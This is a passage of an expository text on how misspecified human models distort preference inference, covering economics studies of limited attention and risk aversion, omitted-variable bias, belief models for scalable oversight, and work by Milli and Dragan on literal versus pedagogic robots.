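People may also choose something because they never looked at the alternatives. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) tested how much this matters in an experiment where they controlled which options people saw. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten goods from the university bookshop. Each screen showed only some of the goods, at random prices. The researchers made a good more likely to appear when its price was high, as a shop might display its most profitable products prominently.

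When economists fitted a logit model that assumed the students always saw all ten goods, they estimated a weight of −0.054 on each extra dollar of price. With the real choice sets, the estimate was −0.173. The students had often bought expensive goods because those were the ones on the screen, so the simple model underestimated how much they minded paying more. It also underestimated how much they liked goods that were rarely shown, and it ranked the good they liked best at any given price sixth out of ten.

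Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then tried to infer the choice sets from purchases alone. Someone who considers every insurance plan should be as likely to switch when her own plan becomes $100 more expensive as when all the others become $100 cheaper. Someone who isn't looking at the other plans won't notice when they get cheaper, but a rise in her own premium may prompt her to look. They used the gap between the two responses to estimate how often people pay attention.

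In the experiment, this method gave a weight on price of −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted the model. Both are close to the −0.173 they got from the real choice sets. The test favoured the method, because the computer had drawn the choice sets exactly as the method assumes.

They then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. In their data on 79,286 people, 94% kept the previous year's plan. A logit model that assumes everyone considered every plan can explain this only if switching is very costly, and it put the cost at $1,224. When the model allowed for inattention, the estimated cost fell to $287, and only 15% of people were estimated to have considered any plan other than their own. People also seemed to dislike risk in this richer model, whereas they had seemed to enjoy it in the simple one.

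The two models give very different predictions for a proposed policy that would automatically move people to the cheapest plan but let them switch back. No government had tried it. In the full-attention model, the policy has no effect because everyone notices and immediately switches back. In the richer model, 96% of those moved stay where they are, and people gain $46 a year on average. If the policy moves only people who would save more than the $287 it costs them to adapt, the average gain rises to $114, or between $400 and $500 for each person moved.

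Variation in taste cannot explain how some households choose car insurance. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues studied 111,890 US households that could choose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000 in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021). The insurer charged the same amount to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay that amount to remove $50 of risk should be willing to pay it again to remove another $100. Almost nobody should therefore choose the $200 deductible, but 15% of households did.

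Barseghyan and colleagues point out that mixed logit can't explain this pattern either if it assumes that people consider every option. The model lets preferences vary widely, but the $200 deductible is a poor choice under almost all of them. A household that never considered the $100 deductible could sensibly choose $200. The researchers estimate that at least 76% of households considered only some of the deductibles. A designer who adds complexity to the wrong part of the model can therefore leave the original error in place.

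They also estimated risk aversion from the choices, assuming only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. They measured it by how much more than the expected loss of $100 a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The average could be anywhere from $62 to $307. When they also assumed a specific random process for how deductibles come to people's attention, the range narrowed to $115–$117 under one process and $211–$216 under another. Most of the precision came from this added assumption, and the data rejected the process that gave the lower figures.

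Barseghyan and colleagues emphasise the bottom of the wide range because earlier studies that assumed full attention had found implausibly high risk aversion. Low risk aversion can explain the data, but the top of the range is higher than the $267 implied by one of those studies, so the choices alone don't establish whether risk aversion is low or high.

Assuming full attention doesn't always make people seem more risk-averse, either. In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) modelled two kinds of household. *Expected-utility* households weigh probabilities correctly but find each further dollar of loss more painful than the last. The others value all dollars equally but exaggerate small probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to 7,736 households, then calculated how much each kind would pay, above the expected loss of $50, to avoid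 a 10% chance of losing $500.

| | Assuming full attention | Allowing for limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all households | $73 | $82 |
| Average for expected-utility households | $195 | $111 |
| Average for households that exaggerate small probabilities | $43 | $58 |
| Share of expected-utility households | 20% | 46% |

The overall average changed by only about a tenth, but the explanation for it changed a great deal. This might not matter to an insurer estimating total demand, but it would matter to an adviser who wants to know whether a customer fears losses or misjudges probabilities. Barseghyan and Molinari note that the figures depend on which gamble one uses. They also estimate that households would gain $30 on average if they considered every option, or $18 if one treats the exaggerated probabilities as a mistake instead of a preference.

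### When the simple model is good enough

Leaving a feature out of the model doesn't always spoil the estimates. Suppose someone choosing between pairs of flats gives quiet a weight of 1 and light a weight of 0.5. Her choices include random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes this a *probit* model. She also cares about neighbourhood, but the learner has no record of it.

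If neighbourhood is unrelated to quiet and light, the learner treats its influence as extra noise. Suppose that influence also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The total noise then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The learner still assumes 1, so both weights shrink by a factor of 1.41, to 0.71 and 0.35. In general, if the missing feature adds variation with standard deviation *s*, every weight shrinks by a factor of √(1 + *s*²). Yatchew and Griliches analysed this effect in *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985). In ordinary linear regression, leaving out an unrelated feature doesn't shrink the other weights.

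Both weights are too small, but quiet still counts twice as much as light, so the learner would trade one for the other correctly. It also predicts average behaviour correctly. If one flat is a unit quieter than another and equally light, it predicts she will pick the quieter one 76% of the time, which is the true average over all neighbourhoods. Later work in econometrics often focuses on such average effects for this reason.

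The average can be a poor guide to a particular choice. The extra quiet raises her chance of picking the flat from 50% to 84% when the neighbourhoods are equally good, but only from 98% to 99.9% when the flat's neighbourhood already puts it ahead by 2.

Now suppose the missing feature is rent, and each unit of quiet adds one unit of rent. If she gives quiet a weight of 1 and rent a weight of −1.5, the combined effect of one more unit of each is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A learner with no record of rent will conclude that she dislikes quiet.

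A model can also assume the wrong shape for the noise. Ruud showed in 1983 that such a model can still get the ratios between weights right if, among options with the same true total value, the average amount of each feature rises or falls in a straight line as that value increases. This holds, for example, when the features jointly follow a bell curve. Because this is a condition on the options, a designer who chooses which comparisons to show people can try to meet it.

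The economists made their largest errors when a factor they left out was correlated with something in the data. In the bookshop experiment, a high price made students more likely to see a good. In Medicare, the only plan people were sure to know about was the one they already had. At the firm, the missing information was mostly about the riskier plan. The simple models attributed the effects of these omitted factors to price, switching costs and risk, respectively.

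The Californian survey differed in that its researchers used an experimental design to decide which vehicles to show. Range and pollution were therefore unlikely to be correlated with anything missing from the model, and their weights relative to price hardly changed. But the relative weights of luggage space and electric power changed a lot. Tastes varied widely on both features, though they also varied widely on vehicle size, whose relative weight hardly changed.

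How much harm too simple a model does also depends on what the estimate is used for. The full-attention model of Medicare exactly reproduces the share of people who kept their plans, because the researchers fitted the switching cost to match it. If the rules stay the same, the model may predict next year's share well. It fails when the government changes the default plan, because predicting the result then requires knowing why people stayed. A value learner is in a similar position when it stops watching a person and starts choosing for her.

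### Measuring how much an assumption matters

In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (2017), Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro proposed a way to calculate how much a wrong assumption would affect an estimate. They first calculate how much the estimate changes when a statistic used to produce it changes slightly. They then multiply this by the error that the wrong assumption would cause in the statistic, which gives the approximate error in the estimate.

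The method applies easily to the earlier snack example, where a learner infers how much someone prefers a salad from how often she picks it. If something outside the model accounts for one percentage point of her choices, the inferred preference is off by about 0.04 when she picks the salad half the time, and by about 0.21 when she picks it 95% of the time. The approximation works only for small errors, so it would help little with an omission as large as inattention in Medicare.

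Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, consider larger departures from the assumed distribution of the unobserved influences. They take every distribution within a chosen distance of it and find the lowest and highest predictions consistent with the data.

For example, suppose someone is indifferent between two snacks at the same price, and buys one of them 73% of the time when it is $1 cheaper. A logit model predicts that she will buy it 88% of the time when it is $2 cheaper. If the noise in her choices could follow any distribution, the figure could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. Restricting the noise to distributions close to the logit one gives a narrower range around 88%, but the researcher has to decide how close they must be.

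Barseghyan and colleagues similarly added random noise to households' choices when they estimated risk aversion. When the noise was about a tenth as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the lower limit on average risk aversion hardly changed. When it was a quarter as large, the limit fell but was still informative. When it was half as large, the data could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

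Sensitivity checks can also help to choose between policies when an important number is unknown. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl couldn't estimate how many people would start reviewing their plans if the government moved them to a new one, or how much effort this would take. Moving people to the cheapest plan, regardless of how much they would save, would turn an average gain of $46 into a loss of $177 if everyone started reviewing their plans at a cost of $200 each. Moving only people who would save a lot still produced an average gain under every assumption the researchers considered plausible.

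## When does a richer human model cost nothing but data?

The economists' richer models often produced very different results from their simple ones, and it was hard to know in advance which feature a simple model had missed. One response is to include every feature that might matter and use the data to remove the ones that don't. Statisticians have a standard argument for this. Suppose a rich human model contains the truth about a person, leaves its extra parameters free and is identified. With enough data, its estimates settle on her true values whether or not she has the bias it allows for. A simple model's estimates do so only if she lacks the bias. The richer model has wider error bars, but more data will narrow them.

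### Leaving a variable out and putting one in

The argument is easiest to follow in linear regression, which explains an outcome *y* as a weighted sum of other variables plus noise. Suppose the truth is

y = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise.

A researcher who leaves out x₂ estimates the weight on x₁ by dividing the covariance of x₁ and *y* by the variance of x₁. Substituting the true formula for *y* turns that covariance into w₁ · Var(x₁) + w₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂). The noise drops out because it is unrelated to x₁. On average, then,

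estimated weight = w₁ + w₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁).

The last term is called omitted-variable bias. The sample size doesn't appear in it, so more data won't shrink it. It is zero only if x₂ has no effect on *y* or is uncorrelated with x₁.

In *Specification Error*, Williams (2015) works through an example with 500 observations and true weights of 3 on x₁ and 2 on x₂. Both variables have a standard deviation of 4 and their correlation is 0.5, so their covariance is 8 and each has a variance of 16. If the model omits x₂, the estimated weight on x₁ is 3 + 2 × 8/16 = 4. The standard error is 0.136, so the estimate is more than seven standard errors from the true weight.

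Now suppose x₂ has no effect and the researcher includes it anyway. The equation is still true, with w₂ = 0, so the estimates are right on average. In Williams's data the weight on x₁ stays at 3, but its standard error rises from 0.112 to 0.129. This happens because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, and she can estimate the effect of x₁ only from the part of its variation that isn't shared with x₂. If their correlation is *r*, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5, she needs a third more data to get the same precision. At 0.9 she needs about five times as much, and at 0.99 about fifty times as much, while at 1 she can't separate the two effects with any amount of data.

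An extra variable can also reduce the amount of data needed. When Williams made x₂ relevant but uncorrelated with x₁, leaving it out still gave the right weight of 3, but the standard error rose from 0.112 to 0.143 because the effect of x₂ became noise.

The econometrician Giles (2014) treats leaving out a relevant variable as a case of imposing a false restriction on the model, and including an irrelevant one as a case of failing to impose a true restriction. A simpler human model nested in a richer one restricts it in the same way, so the argument carries over to models of choice, though in a weaker form. With an irrelevant variable included, regression estimates are right on average at any sample size, while logit estimates only approach the truth as the data grow.

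### A third kind of choice

In the snack example, the salad's true lead was 4, but a learner whose model left out present bias inferred anything from 2 down to −1. Suppose its designers add a free parameter *b*, the weight a person gives to later benefits. It is 0.5 for the person in the example and 1 for someone with no present bias. The rationality coefficient β stays fixed at 1.

The learner now has three unknowns: *b*, the snack's value (*u*) and the salad's value (*v*). Choices made on the spot and a day ahead supply only two numbers, so the learner also needs to see her choose between the snack now and something known to be worth 4 to her now. Nothing in that choice is delayed, so *b* doesn't affect it.

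The log-odds of taking the snack are the logarithm of how often she takes it divided by how often she doesn't. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they equal the difference between the values she acts on:

| Choice | Log-odds of the snack | Person with the bias | Person without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁: snack or salad, on the spot | u − b·v | 1 (snack 73%) | −4 (snack 2%) |
| L₂: snack or salad, a day ahead | b·u − b·v | −2 (snack 12%) | −4 (snack 2%) |
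| L₃: snack now or a known 4 now | u − 4 | 2 (snack 88%) | 2 (snack 88%) |

For the person with the bias, L₃ gives u = 2 + 4 = 6. Then L₁ gives b·v = 6 − 1 = 5, and L₂ gives b·u = 5 − 2 = 3. Dividing 3 by 6 gives b = 0.5, and dividing 5 by 0.5 gives v = 10, so the learner has recovered both her values and her bias.

The same steps work for the person without the bias. Her choices give u = 6, b·v = 10 and b·u = 6, so b = 1 and v = 10. The designers didn't have to know beforehand whether the person had the bias.

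### What the extra parameter costs

These sums use exact log-odds, but a real learner has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. Suppose it sees 1,000 choices of each kind from the person without the bias. If someone takes an option with probability *p*, the variance of the log-odds estimated from *n* choices is about 1/(n·p·(1 − p)). For L₁ and L₂, *p* is 0.018, so the variance is about 0.057.

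A standard technique called the *delta method* converts this into an error in the salad's lead. It multiplies the variance of each measured quantity by the square of how fast the answer changes with that quantity, then adds up the results. The table's formulas give

lead = v − u = −L₂/b, where b = 1 + (L₂ − L₁)/u.

At L₁ = L₂ = −4 and u = 6, raising L₂ by a small amount lowers the lead by 1.67 times that amount. An error in L₂ counts once directly and again through *b*, which adds the extra 4/6. Raising L₁ increases the lead by 0.67 times the change. L₃ has no effect here, because it matters only when L₁ and L₂ differ. The variance of the lead is therefore

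(1.67² + 0.67²) × 0.057 ≈ 0.18,

and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.43.

The simple model correctly assumes that L₁ and L₂ are equal for this person, so it can pool the 2,000 choices between snack and salad. Pooling halves the variance to 0.028, which gives a standard error of 0.17. The richer model has 6.4 times the variance, so it needs about six times as much data to be as precise.

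For the person who does have the bias, the richer model estimates the lead at 4, with a standard error of 0.35. The simple model's estimate of 0.3 is quite wrong, although it is far more precise, with a standard error of 0.04.

If the person has no bias, the richer model's average squared error is about 0.15 higher than the simple model's. If she counts later benefits at half their value, the simple model's squared error is about 13.7, compared with 0.12 for the richer model. A designer who expects either this bias or none should choose the richer model if they think the chance of the bias is more than about 1%.

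The richer model's advantage disappears when the bias is slight. If she discounts later benefits by about 5% instead of 50%, the two models have about the same average squared error, and below that the simple one does better. With ten times the data, this threshold falls to just under 2%. So the case for the richer model gets stronger as data accumulate, and a learner with little data has some reason to ignore small biases.

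Collecting six times the data from one person can also be impractical. At one lunch a day, 3,000 choices take more than eight years, and six times as many take about fifty. In practice, a learner would have to accept a less precise estimate or also use other people's choices, which requires assumptions about how alike people are.

With little data, the estimates can be badly wrong as well as imprecise. In 100 choices on the spot, the person without the bias has a 16% chance of never taking the snack. The estimated L₁ is then minus infinity, so the formulas give infinite weight to later benefits and put the salad's lead at zero. Requiring *b* to be at most 1 prevents this, but the learner then relies on its designers' judgement as well as on the data.

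### Belief models that cover the truth

In the snack example, the designers knew which bias to allow for. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what a learner can do without an exact model of how a person thinks. They study the RLHF problem described earlier, in which raters see or understand only part of an AI system's behaviour and judge what they believe happened.

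Their remedy is to model the rater's beliefs. A *belief model* describes which features of behaviour she might care about, how much of each feature a given behaviour really has, and how much she believes it has from what she sees. The learner looks for values she could place on the features that would explain her feedback, then applies those values to what really happened.

Several sets of values may explain the feedback equally well but differ on how good the behaviour was. Lang and Forré call this difference *ambiguity*, and call a belief model *complete* if there is no ambiguity.

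A learner will rarely have exactly the right belief model, so the paper introduces a weaker requirement called *covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce everything the other can, both the rater's feedback and the behaviour's true value to her. The covering model needn't divide the world into the same features as the rater does. This is close to having the true model nested inside the learner's.

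Lang and Forré prove that a learner will infer the right value for the behaviour if its belief model covers the true one and is complete. Because the model covers the true one, at least one set of feature values fits both the human's feedback and what she really values. The model is also complete, so every set that fits her feedback gives the behaviour the same value, which must be the true value.

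They also prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so enlarging a model can add ambiguity but never reduce it. In their example, which is based on symmetry, one model covers the true model and is complete, but a still larger model is not complete.

With a richer human model, a learner may need more data but still learn the right values. Suppose a rater compares videos of a robot cleaning a kitchen with two counters. The camera shows only the left counter, and she assumes that the right one looks the same in every video. She cares equally about both counters and about nothing else, but the learner's model also allows her to care about speed. The videos show how fast the robot works, so the learner can infer from her comparisons that she doesn't care about speed. It can also infer how much she values a clean left counter. In the model, she values both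 counters equally, so the learner then knows how much she values a clean right counter too.

Now suppose the designers also let the two counters have different values. The new model still contains the truth, but her comparisons give no information about the right counter. The learner therefore can't tell whether that counter is worth cleaning, however many videos she compares, whereas allowing for speed only meant that it needed more data.

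Lang and Forré suggest building covering belief models from *foundation models*, the large, broadly trained networks behind chatbots. A network trained on so much human writing may well represent most of the features people care about, which would help with covering. They describe the idea as preliminary and leave experiments to later work. The proposal also addresses the easier half of the problem, since a network that can represent more is more likely to cover the true belief model, but the result is harder to make complete.

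### People who are still learning

Another way to avoid a false assumption about someone is to assume less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models people who are still finding out what they like or how to get it, such as someone exploring film genres, without specifying how they learn. One version assumes only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average reward she misses per choice by not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero.

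Under this assumption, a learner can find out which option is best for her by treating whatever she chose last time as worth 1 and everything else as worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a machine acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than she loses through her own mistakes.

The learner can't be sure of finding out anything else. Suppose a diner orders the same dish every day. She has no regret whether she likes only that dish or likes every dish on the menu equally. No method can determine from her orders alone which is true. The difference matters as soon as the restaurant runs out of her usual dish.

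The other version makes stronger assumptions: the person always chooses by the Boltzmann formula using her current estimate of each option's value, her estimates approach the truth over time, and the learner knows β. The learner counts how often she has chosen each option and infers the rewards from these frequencies. If her own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the learner's average error also shrinks towards zero.

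Suppose the commuter for whom walking is worth 0, the bus 1 and the bicycle 2 has just moved to the city. She travels at random for 100 days, then settles into Boltzmann choices with β = 1. From her overall frequencies after 200 days, a learner that assumes Boltzmann choices throughout would estimate, on average, that the bicycle beats walking by only 0.9. The estimate rises to 1.7 after 1,000 days and 1.97 after 10,000, close to the true 2. The learner doesn't need to model the first 100 days, because their share of the data shrinks as more days are added. A learner that ignores present bias stays wrong, because that bias doesn't fade in this way.

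The error bound is looser when the person rarely chooses some option, because the learner then has little evidence about it. The Boltzmann version also fits people with limited abilities poorly, according to the paper. Assuming only no-regret behaviour covers more kinds of people, but the learner can then infer little beyond the person's favourite option.

### How the argument can fail

A larger model can still be misspecified. Clarke (2005), in *The Phantom Menace*, criticises political scientists who add control variables for fear of leaving something out, and argues that nothing in the mathematics of regression shows that adding relevant variables reduces omitted-variable bias. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi, in *Balanced Variable Addition in Linear Models*, likewise find that when a short regression and a longer one are both misspecified, the longer one can be further from the truth even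 with unlimited data.

Adding a missing variable can make an estimate worse when the errors from two omissions had cancelled. Suppose someone's rating of a flat rises by 3 for each unit of quiet and by 2 for each unit of light, and falls by 2 for each unit of distance from her office, with all three measured in standard deviations. Quiet flats tend to be lighter and further out, with a correlation of 0.5 for both, while light and distance are uncorrelated. A regression on quiet alone estimates its weight as 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, which is correct only because the errors from omitting light and distance cancel. Adding light removes the first error but makes the second larger, so the estimate falls to 1.67.

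The three-choice model of the snack and the salad can fail in a similar way. Suppose the person has no present bias but chooses as if a snack within reach were worth 2 more than it is. Her log-odds are then −2, −4 and 4. The richer model estimates that she gives later benefits three-quarters of their weight and that the salad is better by 5.3. The simple model, given equal numbers of choices made on the spot and a day ahead, estimates that the salad is better by 2.6. It is actually better by 4, so the extra parameter hardly reduces the error.

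The error is also harder to see with the richer model. The simple model predicts that she will pick the salad equally often in both settings, but she picks it 88% of the time in one and 98% in the other, so a designer can see that the model is wrong. The richer model reproduces all three kinds of choice exactly, so the designer would need a fourth kind to catch its mistake, such as the snack against the thing worth 4 with both arriving tomorrow. The richer model predicts that she will take the snack 95% of the time, but she takes it only 88%.

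The argument also fails if the designers fix the extra parameter at a guess. Suppose they set *b* at 0.5 for a person with no present bias, and the learner watches her order a day ahead. It infers that the salad's lead is 8 when it is really 4, and more data only make it more confident in 8. It could then have her spend up to 8 units of effort for a gain of 4, a net loss of up to 4. A learner that ignored the bias in someone who really had it would infer a lead of 2 instead of 4 from the same kind of orders, and she would lose at most 2.

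Even a model that contains the truth and leaves every parameter free may have parameters that the data can't separate. If β is free as well as *b*, the log-odds of 1, −2 and 2 fit both a person with β = 1 for whom the salad is better by 4 and a person with β = 2 for whom it is better by 1.4. More choices of the same three kinds would never distinguish these two people, though choices between two things of known value would.

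## Can assuming a more sophisticated person be the worse mistake?

A modeller can add a skill to the human model as well as a bias, for instance by assuming that someone who knows a machine is watching will act partly to teach it. Milli and Dragan examined whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or to mistake someone who is just doing the task for a teacher. They found that seeing teaching where there is none is worse, which makes this the clearest case of a simpler human model being safer.

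### Reading too much into one walk

In their example of the grass and the pavement, a *literal* person crosses open grass half the time, while a *pedagogic* person always crosses it. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic. Suppose both robots start out thinking the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits.

When the person crosses the grass, both robots learn that it is open. When she keeps to the pavement, the literal robot becomes 67% sure that the grass is off limits, because her choice was twice as likely in that case. The pedagogic robot becomes certain, because a teacher would have crossed if the grass were open.

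A literal robot that watches a teacher therefore learns too little from the pavement. A pedagogic robot that watches a literal person can become certain of something false, since she takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is open. One way to score the robots is by the average squared gap between the probability they give to "off limits" and the truth, which is 1 or 0:

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
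|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal robot | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Of the two mismatched pairs, the literal robot with the teacher has by far the smaller error.

### A proof in three steps

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every *common-payoff game*, where the person and the robot receive the same payoff. The payoff could be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward it later earns for her. U(person, robot) denotes the payoff of a pair.

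The proof needs two assumptions. Each robot makes a *best response*, meaning that no other robot would do better with the kind of person it assumes. The pedagogic person makes an *improving response*, meaning that she does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. She doesn't have to be a good teacher. Then:

- U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
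- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because teaching a literal robot is an improving response.
- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

The last two lines together put the literal robot with a pedagogic person at or above the pedagogic robot with a literal person.

This compares two mismatched pairs, but a designer chooses only the robot. In the grass example, if the person is literal, wrongly assuming that she is teaching raises the error from 0.17 to 0.25. If she is teaching, wrongly assuming that she is literal raises it from 0 to 0.06. The literal robot therefore has the smaller worst-case error, 0.17 rather than 0.25, and the proof shows that this ordering holds in general. But a designer who thinks the person is more than 60% likely to be teaching would expect a smaller error from the pedagogic robot.

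Failing to recognise teaching can also be the worse mistake. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. A low shape needs both blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who wants the low shape has to put her block at the side. A literal person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to put her block at the side or on top.

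A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the low shape in a literal robot's estimate. If the robot initially gave the low shape a probability below one in three, doubling the odds leaves it below 50%, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, so she has no move that would correct it. A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have signalled this by building upwards, so a block at the side immediately makes it certain that she wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pedagogic robots respond more to what people do, and so give people more control, even if the robots' model of humans is inaccurate.

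They score each correctly placed block as 1 and each wrong one as −1. If there is a 30% chance that the person wants the low shape, and the robot knows this, the pedagogic robot earns 2 with a teacher and averages 1.3 with a literal person, while the literal robot averages 1.4 with either. Milli and Dragan's ranking holds, since 1.4 is more than 1.3. But wrongly assuming a literal person loses 0.6 points, while wrongly assuming a teacher loses only 0.1, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if there is more than a one in seven chance that the person is teaching. This case for the pedagogic robot is theoretical, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume almost perfectly rational people and tested their method only in simulation.

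### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which 60 people steered a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. The experimenters told everyone which colours were safe and paid two cents a point. Half the participants only had to do the task. The others were also told that another person would watch their route and use it to cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too.

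The people who were teaching took roundabout routes through several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles did not reduce the score.

Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal robot and a pedagogic one, and each guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pedagogic robot assumed that people get a bonus at each step for increasing a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The size of the bonus, κ, was the same for everyone. Milli and Dragan took κ and the amount of noise from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, where Ho, Littman and colleagues had chosen both values to match these same routes.

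As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot even did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one with both groups.

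This contradicts the first line of the proof, so one of the assumptions must have failed. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model, so the pedagogic robot was no longer the best response to them.

*Showing versus Doing* found that a standard literal algorithm still learned the reward function better from people who were teaching than from people who were just doing the task. A designer can therefore get this benefit by asking people to teach, without building any assumption about teaching into the learner. Milli and Dragan suggest that making robots easier to teach may be more useful than making them expect teaching.

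### Teachers who didn't teach

One possible explanation is that some of the people asked to teach just did the task. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who only had to do the task, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70% of people were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

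They also tried a model in which each person follows the pedagogic policy with probability α at every step and the literal policy otherwise. The best single value for the group asked to teach was α = 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because a pure model can give almost no probability to a step that someone took. With α = 0.5 for everyone, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time in simulation. With a separate α for each person, its accuracy again fell to 90%, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

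This accounts for only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, and that the literal robot did better with these too. Because they did not identify these departures, it is hard to say whether the literal robot would have the same advantage in another task, or whether a better model of teaching would remove it.

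### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' routes better than the literal model did, but it didn't lead to better inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. In everyday terms, suppose a host wants to know which guests prefer red wine and which prefer white, and each guest answers "red", "either" or "white". Of the three guests who prefer red, two say "red" and one says "either". Of the six who prefer white, four say "white" and two say "either".

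The host considers two models of how guests answer:

| | "red" | "either" | "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers red (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Prefers white (model 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefers white (model 2) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The *predictive likelihood* is the probability a model gives to all the answers, given what each guest prefers. For model 1 it is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033. For model 2 it is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008. Model 1's likelihood is four times as high, and its probabilities match the frequencies of the answers exactly.

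The *inferential likelihood* is the probability that the host assigns to all the guests' true preferences after hearing their answers. Suppose the host starts by thinking that each guest is equally likely to prefer red or white. Under both models, an answer of "red" or "white" makes the host certain of that guest's preference, so only the three guests who said "either" matter. Model 1 leaves the host at 50% for each of them, which gives (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 makes the host two-thirds sure that each prefers white, which is right for two of them and wrong for one, giving (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but its data require a 2.) Model 2 is therefore better at inferring the preferences, even though it is worse at predicting the answers.

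Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. For a fixed prior, the predictive likelihood is proportional to the inferential likelihood multiplied by the probability the model gives to the answers without being given the guests' preferences. This second factor is almost five times as large for model 1 as for model 2, because model 1 better predicts how often each answer comes up overall. With the host's even prior, model 1 predicts that a third of the guests will say "white" and model 2 predicts a sixth, while four of the nine actually do. In the predictive likelihood, this advantage outweighs model 1's slightly worse inferences.

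The example also depends on a mistake in the prior. Twice as many guests prefer white, but the host assumes an even split, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. If the host knew the true proportions, model 1 would have an inferential likelihood of 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. In the tile experiment the prior was correct, because every participant faced each of the eight reward functions once. The example therefore proves that a model can predict better but infer worse, but it doesn't show why this might have happened with the tiles. A wrong model could also gain predictive accuracy in the tile experiment from details unrelated to which colours are safe.

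Milli and Dragan suggest choosing human models by their inferential likelihood instead. This is harder to compute, because each term involves a sum over all possible reward functions. It also requires examples where researchers already know what people want.

### One assumption for everyone

The pedagogic robot's failure doesn't undermine the case for richer models with free, nested parameters. Its model of people is more sophisticated, but κ has the same positive value for everyone. The robot therefore has no more free parameters than the literal robot, and it can't treat a person as literal when the data suggest she is.

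Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) left the corresponding parameters free when they analysed the same routes in *Communication in Action*. Their teaching model contained the literal one as a special case and added three parameters for each participant. For people who were just doing the task, the extra parameters didn't improve the fit significantly (p = 0.15). For people who were teaching, the improvement was highly significant (p < 10⁻³⁹). So the routes contain information about who is teaching, at least when the researchers already know which colours are safe. A value learner would have to infer which colours are safe and whether the person is teaching at the same time.

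Milli and Dragan also tried a more flexible model, with less encouraging results. They had the pedagogic robot assume that people mix literal and pedagogic steps. This describes the teachers far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. Although the mixture contains both pure models, the argument for nested models holds only if the richer model contains the truth, and real teachers seem to have differed from both pure models.

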